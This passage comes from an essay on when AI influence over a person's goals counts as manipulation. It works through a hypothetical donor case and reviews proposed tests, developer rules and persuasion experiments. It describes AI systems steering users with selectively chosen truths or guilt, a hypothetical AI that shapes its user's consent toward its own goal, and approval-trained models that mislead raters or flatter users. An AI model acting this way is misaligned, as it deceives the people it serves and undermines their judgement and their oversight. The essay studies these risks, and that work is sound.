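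The same losses can occur without anything we would ordinarily call an aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different content and keeps whatever gets more people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. It might end up using methods we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them deliberately. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation does not require an intention to lead people astray. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. A developer who rewarded a system whenever a donor switched, and never checked how it achieved this, would be negligent in much this way. The system might learn to leave out the small donors without anyone having decided that it should, and Mara would be no better off than if someone had.

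So a defender of the reply should not base it on persuasion itself. Mara loses agency when a system bypasses her judgement, or when it leaves out something she needs and gives her no way to allow for the omission. Honest argument does neither, even when it is meant to change her mind. By this standard she lost some agency in version 2, though she could have regained it with one call to the shelter if she had known there was anything to ask.

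## What test could separate informing people from steering them?

An engineer can't make a system respect Mara's judgement just by instructing it not to bypass that judgement, because somebody first has to decide which conversations count as bypassing it. AI safety researchers have proposed several tests. A good one would be possible to apply, and it would permit the accurate report, forbid the appeal to guilt, and give a sensible result for the selected truths and the moral argument Mara took on trust.

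### What would she have wanted otherwise?

In *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), Max Harms suggests comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalising the AI for any difference. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reports that Harms offers this only as a stopgap. He admits that it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy, but he doesn't know how to define the value changes that people would welcome.

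If every goal counts as a value, the accurate report fails this test, because without it Mara would still be paying the shelter. But Harms means only final goals, so an AI could still tell him that a shop is closed. On that reading, the report passes as long as it changed only where Mara gives. But the selected truths may pass too, since they misled her about the shelter without changing her wish to help animals. A moral argument that made her care more about hens would fail, even if she fully understood it and was grateful for it. So the test is too strict about moral arguments, and it is lax enough about misleading facts that it would need a separate rule about honesty.

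Harms allows one exception, which is that an AI may tell someone moving stories about animals if this offsets some other pressure and brings him closer to the values he would have had. Suppose the accurate report made Mara a little fonder of hens as a side effect. The system would then have a reason to tell her touching stories about dogs until she was back where she started, even though the rule is meant to prevent influence.

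One test would compare Mara's new goal with what she would conclude after unlimited reflection. This test would permit teaching, but its result would depend only on the direction in which the system moves her. If long reflection would lead her to the hens, then the guilt pushed her in the right direction and would count as good counsel.

Byrnes lists several doubts about this standard. A person with infinite time might go mad. The reflection might have no definite result, or one we wouldn't like, and it is unclear how many people would end up with true beliefs. An AI that followed the standard might also refuse correction from people as they are now. Finally, the result could depend on the order in which a person considers things. If Mara would come to favour dogs by thinking about friendship first, but hens by thinking about pain first, there is no single conclusion to compare her with.

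One commenter on Byrnes's post replies that we could combine the conclusions from all the paths that should count. Which paths should count depends on the person's values, which the procedure was supposed to find. The commenter accepts that this is circular and hopes that the values and the choice of paths will settle into a stable answer.

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* proposes combining the lives in which nothing rewrote Mara's brain. This has a different drawback, because some of those lives contain no superintelligent AI. Suppose there is a sound argument about hens that Mara could follow but would never come across without such an AI. The more weight the lives without the AI get, the less the argument counts towards what she would legitimately decide, however good it is.

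### Counting the options she has left

Mitelut and colleagues would have AI systems protect agency directly. They define it as the future availability of goals that are good for a person and that she is able to achieve. Each goal gᵢ open to her at time t has a value f(gᵢ,ₜ), which combines its contribution to her well-being with her capacity to achieve it. Her agency is the sum

Fₜ = Σᵢ f(gᵢ,ₜ).

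An AI that maximised this sum could make up for destroying one goal by improving another. To prevent this, the method multiplies the new value of any goal that has lost value by a penalty factor, ζᵢ. The AI adds up the penalised values for everyone its action would affect, adds the approval it expects from the person it is helping, and picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose that supporting the shelter is worth 5 to Mara. Helping hens is worth only 2, because she doesn't know which hen charities do any good. After the accurate report, helping hens is worth 6 and the shelter is still worth 5. Her agency has risen from 7 to 11 and she has lost nothing, so the report passes. But the other three versions can pass for the same reason. Even when the system selects its facts or appeals to her guilt, it tells her about a good hen charity and leaves the shelter open to her. The formula measures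 what she can do, and has no term for whether her choice is her own.

The formula also gives an odd result when an option disappears. Mitelut and colleagues want to allow for losses of agency that no gain could outweigh, which requires a negative penalty factor, say −10. If an AI-run government shrinks the shelter until it is worth 1 to Mara, and doubles the value of helping hens to 12, her score is 12 − 10 × 1 = 2. If it closes the shelter instead, her score is 12 − 10 × 0 = 12, which is higher than before the government did anything. Multiplying the penalty factor by the amount lost, instead of the amount left, would fix this.

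They acknowledge that predicting how every action will affect everyone's future goals would take an enormous amount of computation. As a practical substitute, they suggest checking actions against basic rights, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In their simulation, an AI's small nudges narrowed a human's choices. When they repeated it with a hard limit on how far the AI could change an option's value, the human's choices stayed more varied, a result they call trivial. To set such a limit for an assistant, a developer would need to measure how much a conversation had changed the value someone places on her options, and would still have to decide whether changes that came from learning something should count toward the limit.

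### What is the system aiming for?

Perhaps the system should give Mara relevant information without considering how the information would affect her goals. This test permits the report and forbids the selected truths and the guilt. It also permits version 4, if the system only stated its view when she asked.

Byrnes sees considerable merit in this approach but rejects it. He thinks advanced AI will matter most for discovering important truths and explaining them to people, and that nobody can explain a new and unintuitive idea without caring whether the listener understands it. He wants an AI like a disagreeable nerd who notices where people are confused and plans how to correct their misunderstandings. Such an AI aims to change people's beliefs, and because desires depend on beliefs, it partly aims to change their desires too.

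One commenter on Byrnes's post would keep indifference as the general rule, with limited exceptions. When people ask for help with a question, the AI could try to improve their beliefs about it without considering what they will do as a result. It could sometimes volunteer a view because of its likely consequences, provided that it did so openly, without trying too hard, and with arguments a human could understand. For example, an AI helping a company write rules for AI systems might expect one of the rules to work badly. It should leave a note explaining why, rather than frame the discussion so that the company chooses a different rule. The commenter concedes that an AI restricted in this way may do lower-quality work, which is what Byrnes fears.

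Another commenter suggests that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, and leave the conclusion to them. If Mara understood the case for hens and dismissed it out of prejudice, the system would not try to change her mind. This seems the better answer to Byrnes, since a teacher can check whether a pupil can explain an argument without checking whether she agrees. But the aim has to cover everything that matters to the question. A system that made sure Mara understood the cages but never mentioned the small donors would have met the aim only for the side it favored.

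Sincerely wanting to be understood doesn't make what someone says true, either. A third commenter points out that a well-meaning conspiracy theorist also wants people to grasp something important, and may feel exactly as Byrnes's nerd does.

Another proposal from the same discussion is to check whether different listeners reach different results, since an AI's aims are hard to observe directly. A system set on a particular result will adapt its arguments to each listener until all of them reach it, so an observer can predict the result without knowing anything about the listener. If the system is giving counsel, different listeners will often reach different results. A developer could test this with simulated donors, half of whom want to help as many animals as possible and half of whom care most about loyalty to one place. If nearly everyone in both groups switches to the hens, the developer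 should be suspicious. If most of the first group switch and most of the second stay, the system is probably responding to what they care about. The test works less well for plain facts, because if the shelter has closed, everyone who asks should end up believing that it has.

### Would her view survive more questions?

Koralus uses the philosophy tutorial as a model of joint inquiry that goes well. A good tutor makes sure a student knows the main positions and questions, and helps her reach a considered view. The tutor's opinion influences which questions come up, but a student may finish the course without knowing that opinion, and can disagree with it and still do well.

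This model's standard is what Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it whichever questions she took up from an appropriate range, even if she hasn't asked them all. For example, someone in a hurry might order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same after thinking about nutrition and delivery times. An accurate banner in the app showing the area's most popular dishes would leave all his options open, but it might lead him to order a popular dish for fear of missing out, which he wouldn't defend as a reason.

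After the accurate report, Mara would probably keep her judgement under further questioning. After the selected truths, she might change her mind if asked who else pays for the shelter. If guilt drove her switch, she might reverse it after asking herself whether the guilt was a good reason. In version 4, she would have no answers of her own to most questions about the moral argument, and Koralus's tutor would not be satisfied with a student who only repeated a view. Of the tests so far, this one fits the four cases best.

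Because a manipulator can ask questions too, Koralus also requires that the system itself try to reach judgements that survive questioning. He wants people to own and control their systems, keep their conversations private, and choose which communities' questions the system draws on.

It is hard to decide which questions are appropriate, and Koralus grants that no inquiry can settle this completely. He thinks people enjoying a lovely dinner with friends needn't ask whether they could find even better company at another table. Perhaps someone happily supporting her local shelter needn't ask whether other animals need the money more. But he also thinks it would be irrational to refuse to recognise a better option once we see it. A system can therefore unsettle a reasonable goal just by raising the question, and even an honest tutor has to choose which questions to raise.

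### Which changes of mind are legitimate?

AI safety researcher Abram Demski prefers to ask whether Mara's change of mind was legitimate. In *Legitimate Deliberation* he begins with the conditions under which one person endorses another's opinion. Alice endorses Bob's probability for some claim if she expects that, on learning it, she would adopt it. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen applied this idea to one person at two times. His reflection principle requires people to endorse their own future opinions. If P₀ is Mara's probability now and P₁ is her probability later, then

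P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

Her present probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have. For the report on the shelter's management, that average was 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which was Mara's confidence before she read it. She could expect to change her mind, but she could not predict in which direction.

Suppose she hears that an evening with the system in version 3 leaves almost everyone about 30 per cent confident in their old charity, whatever the charity is like. The reflection principle implies that she should lower her confidence to 30 per cent before she has the conversation. That would be absurd, and the sensible response is to distrust opinions people form this way.

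Van Fraassen's principle therefore has exceptions, and Demski focuses on them. In a year, Mara will know less than she does now about what she had for lunch yesterday. People also have good reason not to endorse what they will think while dreaming, exhausted or drunk, and courts may refuse to enforce a contract that somebody signed while drunk. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Demski adds that many people avoid heroin even though they predict they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in themselves as legitimate.

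By this test, the report changed Mara's mind legitimately and the guilt did not. The selected truths fail if she would have discounted them had she known how the system chose them. Deferring to the system can pass the test. A chess novice can't predict or explain a grandmaster's next move but would gladly copy it, and Mara might have equally good grounds for adopting the system's moral judgement.

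The reflection principle rules out influences that distort belief, but not steering by someone who designs an honest inquiry to suit his own ends. The judge in the prosecutor's case satisfied the principle exactly, since the prosecutor's tests never changed her average belief in guilt.

The principle also doesn't explain what makes something an exception. Demski lists dozens of features that make reasoning more trustworthy, such as having few assumptions, not being tailored to a particular conclusion, and having survived attempts to disprove it. He suspects that no simple theory covers them all. He also warns against training an AI to maximise people's endorsement, because the highest-scoring option would probably exploit some flaw in how people decide what to endorse. He hopes that an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy could work with people to improve that idea.

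A commenter replies that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict, even within one person, so improving them could produce quite different results. Demski admits that ruling out many ways to manipulate people but missing a few could be catastrophic. Byrnes thinks "legitimate" is a more helpful word than "non-manipulative", but sees it as a name for a complicated mixture of wishes, not a precise definition.

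### A vote among future selves

If guilt has won Mara over, she may be glad that it did, so her approval afterwards proves little. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, sketched a way round this in an appendix to its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting AI systems to report what they know). A commenter on Byrnes's post, who has low confidence in the details, summarises the idea as follows. Each action the system could take would lead to a future version of Mara. The system may take an action only if these future selves, on the whole, like it. They can ask an honest AI what happened in the other futures, and they can pass their vote to someone they trust more.

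If the system showed Mara an irresistible advertisement for paperclips, the self who saw it would want a world full of them. But most of her future selves would not have seen it, and they would hate the result when they learned of it. The guilt in version 3 would probably fail the test for the same reason, while few of her selves would object to the accurate report.

The commenter's main example shows how the test handles values that depend on the order of events. Suppose the system can give Mara a long series of experiences, each of which makes her care more about cats or more about dogs. The first shifts her preference by half a unit, the next by a quarter, the next by an eighth, and so on. If the first three favour cats and all the rest favour dogs, she ends up 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 − 1/8 = 3/4 of a unit closer to cats. If the first three favour dogs and the rest favour cats, she ends up 3/4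 of a unit closer to dogs. A system that controls the order can move her preference almost anywhere within one unit of where it began.

The vote removes most of this power. If each experience is equally likely to favour cats or dogs, her future selves are spread evenly from one unit on the cats' side to one unit on the dogs' side, and they average out to her current position. Under most ways of combining their views, the system would have to leave her there.

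But suppose one powerful experience would shift her a full unit towards cats, and nothing comparable would shift her towards dogs. If half of her future selves have had it, the average moves 0.5 units towards cats. If the experience would take an elaborate and unlikely arrangement, perhaps those selves should get only a tenth of the weight, and the average moves 0.1. If it would take an elaborate arrangement to shield her from it, perhaps they should get nine tenths, and the average moves 0.9. Mara's month at the hen sanctuary could be such an experience, in which case whoever sets the weights has a good deal of influence over how much she should come to care about hens.

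Nobody can hold the vote, so the system would have to predict the outcome. The commenter expects the method to give terrible results for extremely capable systems if only future humans voted, but thinks it could work if people handed their votes to a trustworthy AI before systems became that capable. The commenter also recalls that at least one researcher came to believe, after further thought, that the sketch was not enough.

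### Rules that people set in advance

Mara could also decide before the conversation what kinds of influence she will accept. One commenter on Byrnes's post would let an AI refine his predictions as long as it was honest, but would want it to ask before changing his preferences, even for a change he would probably agree to, such as enjoying salads more than burgers. Byrnes agrees that the judgement should come beforehand, because someone who has been successfully brainwashed will be happy about it afterwards.

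This approach works for people who want different things from AI systems. Mara could ask for facts and no moral arguments, while her sister asks for the best arguments against everything she believes. Mara could even decide in advance to defer to the system on certain questions.

However, the value of her consent depends on how well she can predict what she is agreeing to. Another commenter points out that people often agree to therapy or coaching and later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them.

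A capable system might also influence the user's consent. Two commenters discuss an AI that obeys its user but wants the future to contain as many pink ponies as possible. The more optimistic one imagines the user telling it to disclose anything he might consider manipulative. The AI replies that it plans to keep describing futures in ways that emphasise how wonderful ponies are, which he can then forbid. If he knowingly lets it continue and ends up wanting ponies, perhaps he simply likes them.

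The other commenter expects the AI to influence whether the user asks at all, or to arrange for someone else to ask. It could also choose plans that sound harmless when described honestly. The user might then approve every step, even though he would be horrified if he could watch the whole process from outside.

The optimist may be right that an AI which really wants to follow instructions would not look for ways around them. But then the AI's motives protect the user, and the AI only learns from his rule what he wants. The rule is also most reliable if he sets it before the AI has influenced him, which is difficult for someone who has used AI assistants for years.

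### What developers tell their systems

AI companies have not waited for an exact definition. They write rules in ordinary language and train their models to apply them with judgement.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models focuses on how Claude influences people. It says Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where this is accurate and relevant. Claude should also not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. The constitution includes a rough check. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The constitution allows for people relying on AI for things they can't check, as they rely on a good doctor, but says their trust should depend on whether the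 AI is in fact reliable.

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on the aim. The assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, for example by concealing relevant facts or by selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. This is close to the indifference test, but it doesn't make the assistant indifferent to the truth, since the assistant is also meant to correct errors and offer context the user may not have asked for.

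Both documents rule out the selected truths of version 2 but leave more room for argument about the guilt. The hens really do suffer, so an appeal to Mara's feelings about them could be accurate and relevant. But the system kept up the pressure, and that counts against it. Anthropic's text makes the judgment of version 4 depend on whether Mara had good reason to think the system reliable about ethics, a question the philosophers of deference could not resolve.

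Byrnes describes an approach that he expects people who work on language models to find obvious, in which the AI learns a human sense of which interactions are good and bad, and learns to avoid manipulation as part of that. He worries that AI systems could gradually change the human judgement and culture they learn from. If people slowly got used to being steered, a system that copied their standards would classify less and less steering as bad.

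### The price of a strict rule

Each of these tests can forbid too much as well as too little, and people can also be too strict about what they let persuade them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that AI that can argue convincingly for any view might make people more stubborn and sceptical about arguments in general. People are already hard to persuade of new ethical or political beliefs, even when they can't think of a counterargument, and now that they know about deepfakes, they can dismiss any image from a source they don't recognise.

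They expect AI research to uncover important new truths, some as disruptive as the theory of evolution or the discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. They suggest the greatest danger may be that society does not take such ideas seriously enough, partly because people have hardened themselves against AI persuasion.

If Mara refused to let anything an AI system told her affect her goals, she would be safe from the selected truths and the guilt, but she would also get no benefit from the accurate report. She would keep spending her money based on what she already believed, which may include claims from the shelter's own advertising.

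MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that people can learn to be selective. AI systems could earn trust by making forecasts that people can check, and that trust might extend to subjects that are harder to check. Other systems could examine arguments and point out subtle attempts at manipulation, including by AI. Such a checker could help Mara in version 2 just by telling her what the first system had left out, which wouldn't require a definition of manipulation. However, a checker from the same developer might leave out the same things.

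## What do experiments show about how AI systems change minds?

In experiments with tens of thousands of participants, researchers have measured how much people's opinions change when they talk to AI systems. Few of these experiments were about autonomy, but they are relevant to Mara's case if we ask whether people changed their minds because they received accurate reasons or because of something else.

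### Conspiracy theories

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with an AI system considerably reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had said they believed, and that the effect was still there two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that counterevidence would hardly move people who believe conspiracy theories, because they hold those beliefs for reasons other than evidence. But besides presenting counterevidence, the AI was polite, wrote at length and answered objections, and the researchers had introduced it as neutral.

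*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested which of these features mattered by removing them one at a time. In two experiments, 2,193 American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after hearing from an AI system. In the first experiment, the usual conversation lowered the average rating by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6.

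Belief fell about as much when the researchers told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them (11.6 points), when they presented the conversation as a debate (11.9), and when they told the AI to be brief, which halved the length of its replies (13.8). When they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, which was not reliably less. It fell by only 3.8 points when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

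Without facts, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. In 91 per cent of its opening messages, it acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked people to think about those affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. This was a milder form of what the system did to Mara in version 3, and it worked much less well than evidence. But conspiracy theories are claims about what happened, so feelings may matter more when the question is whom to help.

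In the second experiment, a single message tailored to a person's own reasons had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full dialogue.

People who changed their minds may still have been deferring to the AI. Those who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was large even among those who trusted it little. Costello and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Esther Boissin and others, in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much. This makes it unlikely that people were simply in awe of a machine, but it is weaker evidence against deference, because people defer to human experts too.

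What people wrote afterwards is better evidence. The researchers asked those whose belief had weakened to explain in a sentence or two what they had found persuasive. Most mentioned facts and logic that addressed their own claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. So at least some of them could explain why their belief had weakened. But they wrote this right after the conversation, and the question assumed that something the AI said had persuaded them.

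The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the usual effect. Warning people about the AI's aim could therefore have reduced its influence by a third without the researchers detecting it. The instruction to avoid facts also removed sources and precise detail, so we can't say which of these mattered most. Still, of all the experiments on AI persuasion, these come closest to version 1, because people had reasons for their beliefs, the AI answered those reasons, and its answers changed their minds.

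### More claims, less accuracy

People who respond to evidence can reach wrong conclusions if the evidence is false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied this on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position and compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The figures here come from the July 2025 preprint, and *Science* published the study later that year.

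The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points unless it says otherwise.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | +1.6 | Larger models were more accurate, if developers had trained them the same way afterwards |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | 12.5 fewer accurate claims |
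| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with simply being persuasive | +2.3 | In the newer GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicted would persuade best (open models) | +2.3 | 2.2 fewer accurate claims |
| Training on conversations that had persuaded people (open models) | +0.3, possibly due to chance | 4.9 more accurate claims |

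In this study, giving the models personal information about the people they were talking to added only 0.4 points to persuasion on average, though many people fear that AI systems will persuade by exploiting such information. The number of factual claims mattered far more, accounting for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between the conditions. Models told to present facts were more persuasive than models told to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values.

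This finding seems only partly good news for anyone who hopes that AI systems change minds by giving reasons, because the changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points. In those conditions, about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

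The persuasion does not seem to have depended on the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not measurably more persuasive. A model under pressure to produce many claims may run out of true ones that help its case. If so, an honest system might persuade nearly as well. This makes version 2 more worrying, because a system that picked its facts carefully could pass every fact-check and keep most of its influence over Mara.

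### Debaters and fundraisers

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human writing in experiments. Later that year, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems were more persuasive than people who persuade professionally or competitively. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human.

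Ordinary online workers moved people's opinions on British political issues by 4.7 points compared with a control group. The best performers in a persuasion tournament moved them by 7.2 points, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of the debaters returned after two days of practice against the AI, they did slightly better, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

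The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and began almost at once. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited its replies to about 55 words and made it wait a minute and a half before replying. With these restrictions, it also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims very closely predicted persuasion.

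Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why the number of claims matters. Each claim may strengthen the case a little. A long list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without assessing the claims themselves. If so, the system bypasses their judgement even though it only argues.

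Two results suggest that people assessed the claims less well than they thought. Those who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that one had learned a lot. Reasons-responsiveness can fail in this way without anybody noticing, because people respond to what looks like a reason and cannot tell from the conversation which reasons are real.

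These findings seem to conflict with the experiment on conspiracy theories, where a shorter and less detailed conversation worked just as well. But the shorter conversation still contained about 18 claims, and the experiment could have detected only a large difference. A conspiracy theory may also depend on a few mistakes that the right facts can correct, while no single fact is likely to settle an argument about tax.

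The fundraising experiment is the closest to Mara's situation. After a conversation with either an AI system or a professional canvasser, 2,547 people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. A control group of 341 people first had a conversation about something else. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI had instructions to share concrete facts about what donations achieve. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21 pence more after talking to the AI.

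The fundraising AI told people what their money could do, as the system in version 1 told Mara. But Mara had asked, and her report covered the case for each charity. The fundraising AI was promoting one charity and had no reason to mention a better one. Its success shows that facts about impact can persuade people to give, but not that those people were in a better position to decide where their money should go. The amount was also small, and someone may give up 21 pence more easily than 30 euros a month.

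### What is left afterwards

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the same people again. Among the 2,782 who rated their political opinions a second time, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People from the fundraising experiment received another £1, and those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more than those who had talked to a canvasser.

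People who lost their new opinions may still have really held them, since people forget good reasons as well as bad ones and hear other arguments in the meantime. The change in belief about conspiracy theories lasted much better, at least over two months. Perhaps it is easier to remember why a particular theory is wrong than to remember 37 claims about public policy, although nobody has tested this explanation directly.

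Averages can also hide very different reactions. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI. About half of them moved by an average of 4 points out of 100, while the others moved by about 44. The people in the second group changed mostly early on, then drifted partly back. The two groups contained only 44 and 40 people, so the exact figures may not replicate. But if the pattern is right, the average shift could be 20 points even though hardly anyone moved by close to that amount.

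The same study found that messages appealing to authority tended to persuade people less, and an older set of 750 debates showed the same tendency. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people do not defer to a message merely because it invokes an expert.

Help from an AI system can also affect how well people judge claims without it, which is harder to see in surveys. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month while they judged whether news items were real or fake. An AI system discussed the items with them, presented evidence and tried to correct their mistakes. With its help, their accuracy rose by 21 per cent. But when they judged new items on their own in the fourth week, they did 15.3 per cent worse than at the start.

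In advance, the researchers had removed every news item that the system misjudged, so it steered people towards the right answers. If the decline is real, people can receive good evidence, reach true beliefs and still become worse at reaching them unaided. The study had 67 people, so the size of the decline is very uncertain. The system's task was also to persuade people about each item, and a system designed to teach them how to spot fakes might do better. But the result gives some support to the commenter who worried that people who rely on AI would lose their skills, and the system wasn't persuading people towards a false or self-serving goal.

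### People who ask to be told

In the persuasion experiments, researchers decided what the AI should argue for, but in ordinary use people often ask an AI what to think or do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them.

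Under one definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A true belief therefore cannot disempower her merely by changing what she does. Deference disempowers her only if it leads her to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't reflect her values.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

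In most of these cases, people seem to have sought the AI's guidance rather than been pressured into accepting it. They asked whether they were in the right, whether a partner was manipulative or what message to send, and the AI gave them a verdict or a script. Where beliefs were at risk, the AI most often agreed too readily with something the person already suspected. In some conversations, it agreed with people who believed that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them.

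Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, people seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages the AI wrote for them and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". People who had adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them, so a test based on regret would miss most of these cases.

The study found no confirmed case in which somebody had adopted a value judgement that wasn't authentically theirs. Such cases may be rare, or they may just seldom leave a trace in a transcript. If Mara had deferred to the system about hens and been content with the result, the researchers would have found no sign of it in her conversation.

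### Training an AI to please

An AI system may agree too readily partly because of how developers train it. A common method is to ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict these preferences, and reward the AI for answers that the second model scores highly. Developers now also use other methods, but human ratings remain central.

Training an AI on people's approval works as long as they prefer correct answers. Suppose raters judge two systems on 100 difficult questions each. The first gets 70 right, and the raters spot 20 of its 30 mistakes, so they approve 80 answers. The second gets only 60 right but argues so well that the raters spot just 10 of its 40 mistakes, so they approve 90. Training on approval would favour the second system, although it is wrong more often and nobody intended to train a system that misleads people.

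The political experiments had a similar result. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose the replies most likely to change people's opinions. They did not tell it to prefer false ones, but the open models became more persuasive and less accurate. Changing someone's opinion differs from winning their approval, but in both cases the reward depends on how people react, and a false answer can produce the desired reaction as well as a true one.

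Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations Claude users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. They also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes ranked the more disempowering answer higher.

In experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025, people who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make up. They also rated the flattering answers higher. An AI trained on those ratings would learn to give more flattering advice.

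As a remedy, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 showing raters a simulation of what would probably happen if someone followed the advice, before asking them to rate it. A rater who sees that following a flattering answer would probably end a friendship may no longer give it a thumbs-up.

This should help where the consequences are clear and the simulation is accurate. It would help less with the people who went on believing in conspiracies against them, since they might interpret every consequence as further proof. It would also do little for Mara. If the system in version 2 had led her to the hen charity, she could look back a year later, read about the hens she had helped and give the advice the highest rating, still without knowing about the small donors.

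### What a change of opinion can't tell us

Suppose an experiment found that Mara's support for the hen charity rose by 20 points after each of the four versions. That result would not distinguish between the versions, although almost all theories of autonomy do. A shift in opinion shows that something influenced her, and even the strongest critic and the strongest defender of the deterministic objection agree on that.

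Finding no change in opinion would be no more informative. Mara might have weighed the report carefully and decided to stay with the shelter, or she might have kept her opinion while getting used to asking the system before every decision, like the people who had it write their messages.

Moore and colleagues had the AI argue against whatever each person leaned towards, so it took different sides of the same question with different people. On average, people moved towards the position it argued for. A system that can move people in whichever direction its instructions require has some of the power that worried Pettit, even though there may have been good arguments on both sides that people hadn't heard. The participants also had no way of knowing that the AI would have argued the opposite to someone who leaned the other way.

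Researchers could test autonomy more directly, but they would first have to choose a theory of autonomy. To apply Christman's test, they could tell people how the AI had selected its claims and ask whether they wanted to keep their new opinion. To test reasons-responsiveness, they could supply the facts the AI left out a week later and see who changed their mind again. They could also test understanding, as Hills describes it, by asking people to explain their new view in their own words and apply it to a case the AI never mentioned.

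The results could easily differ, because someone who can't explain her new view may still be content to have taken an AI's word for it.
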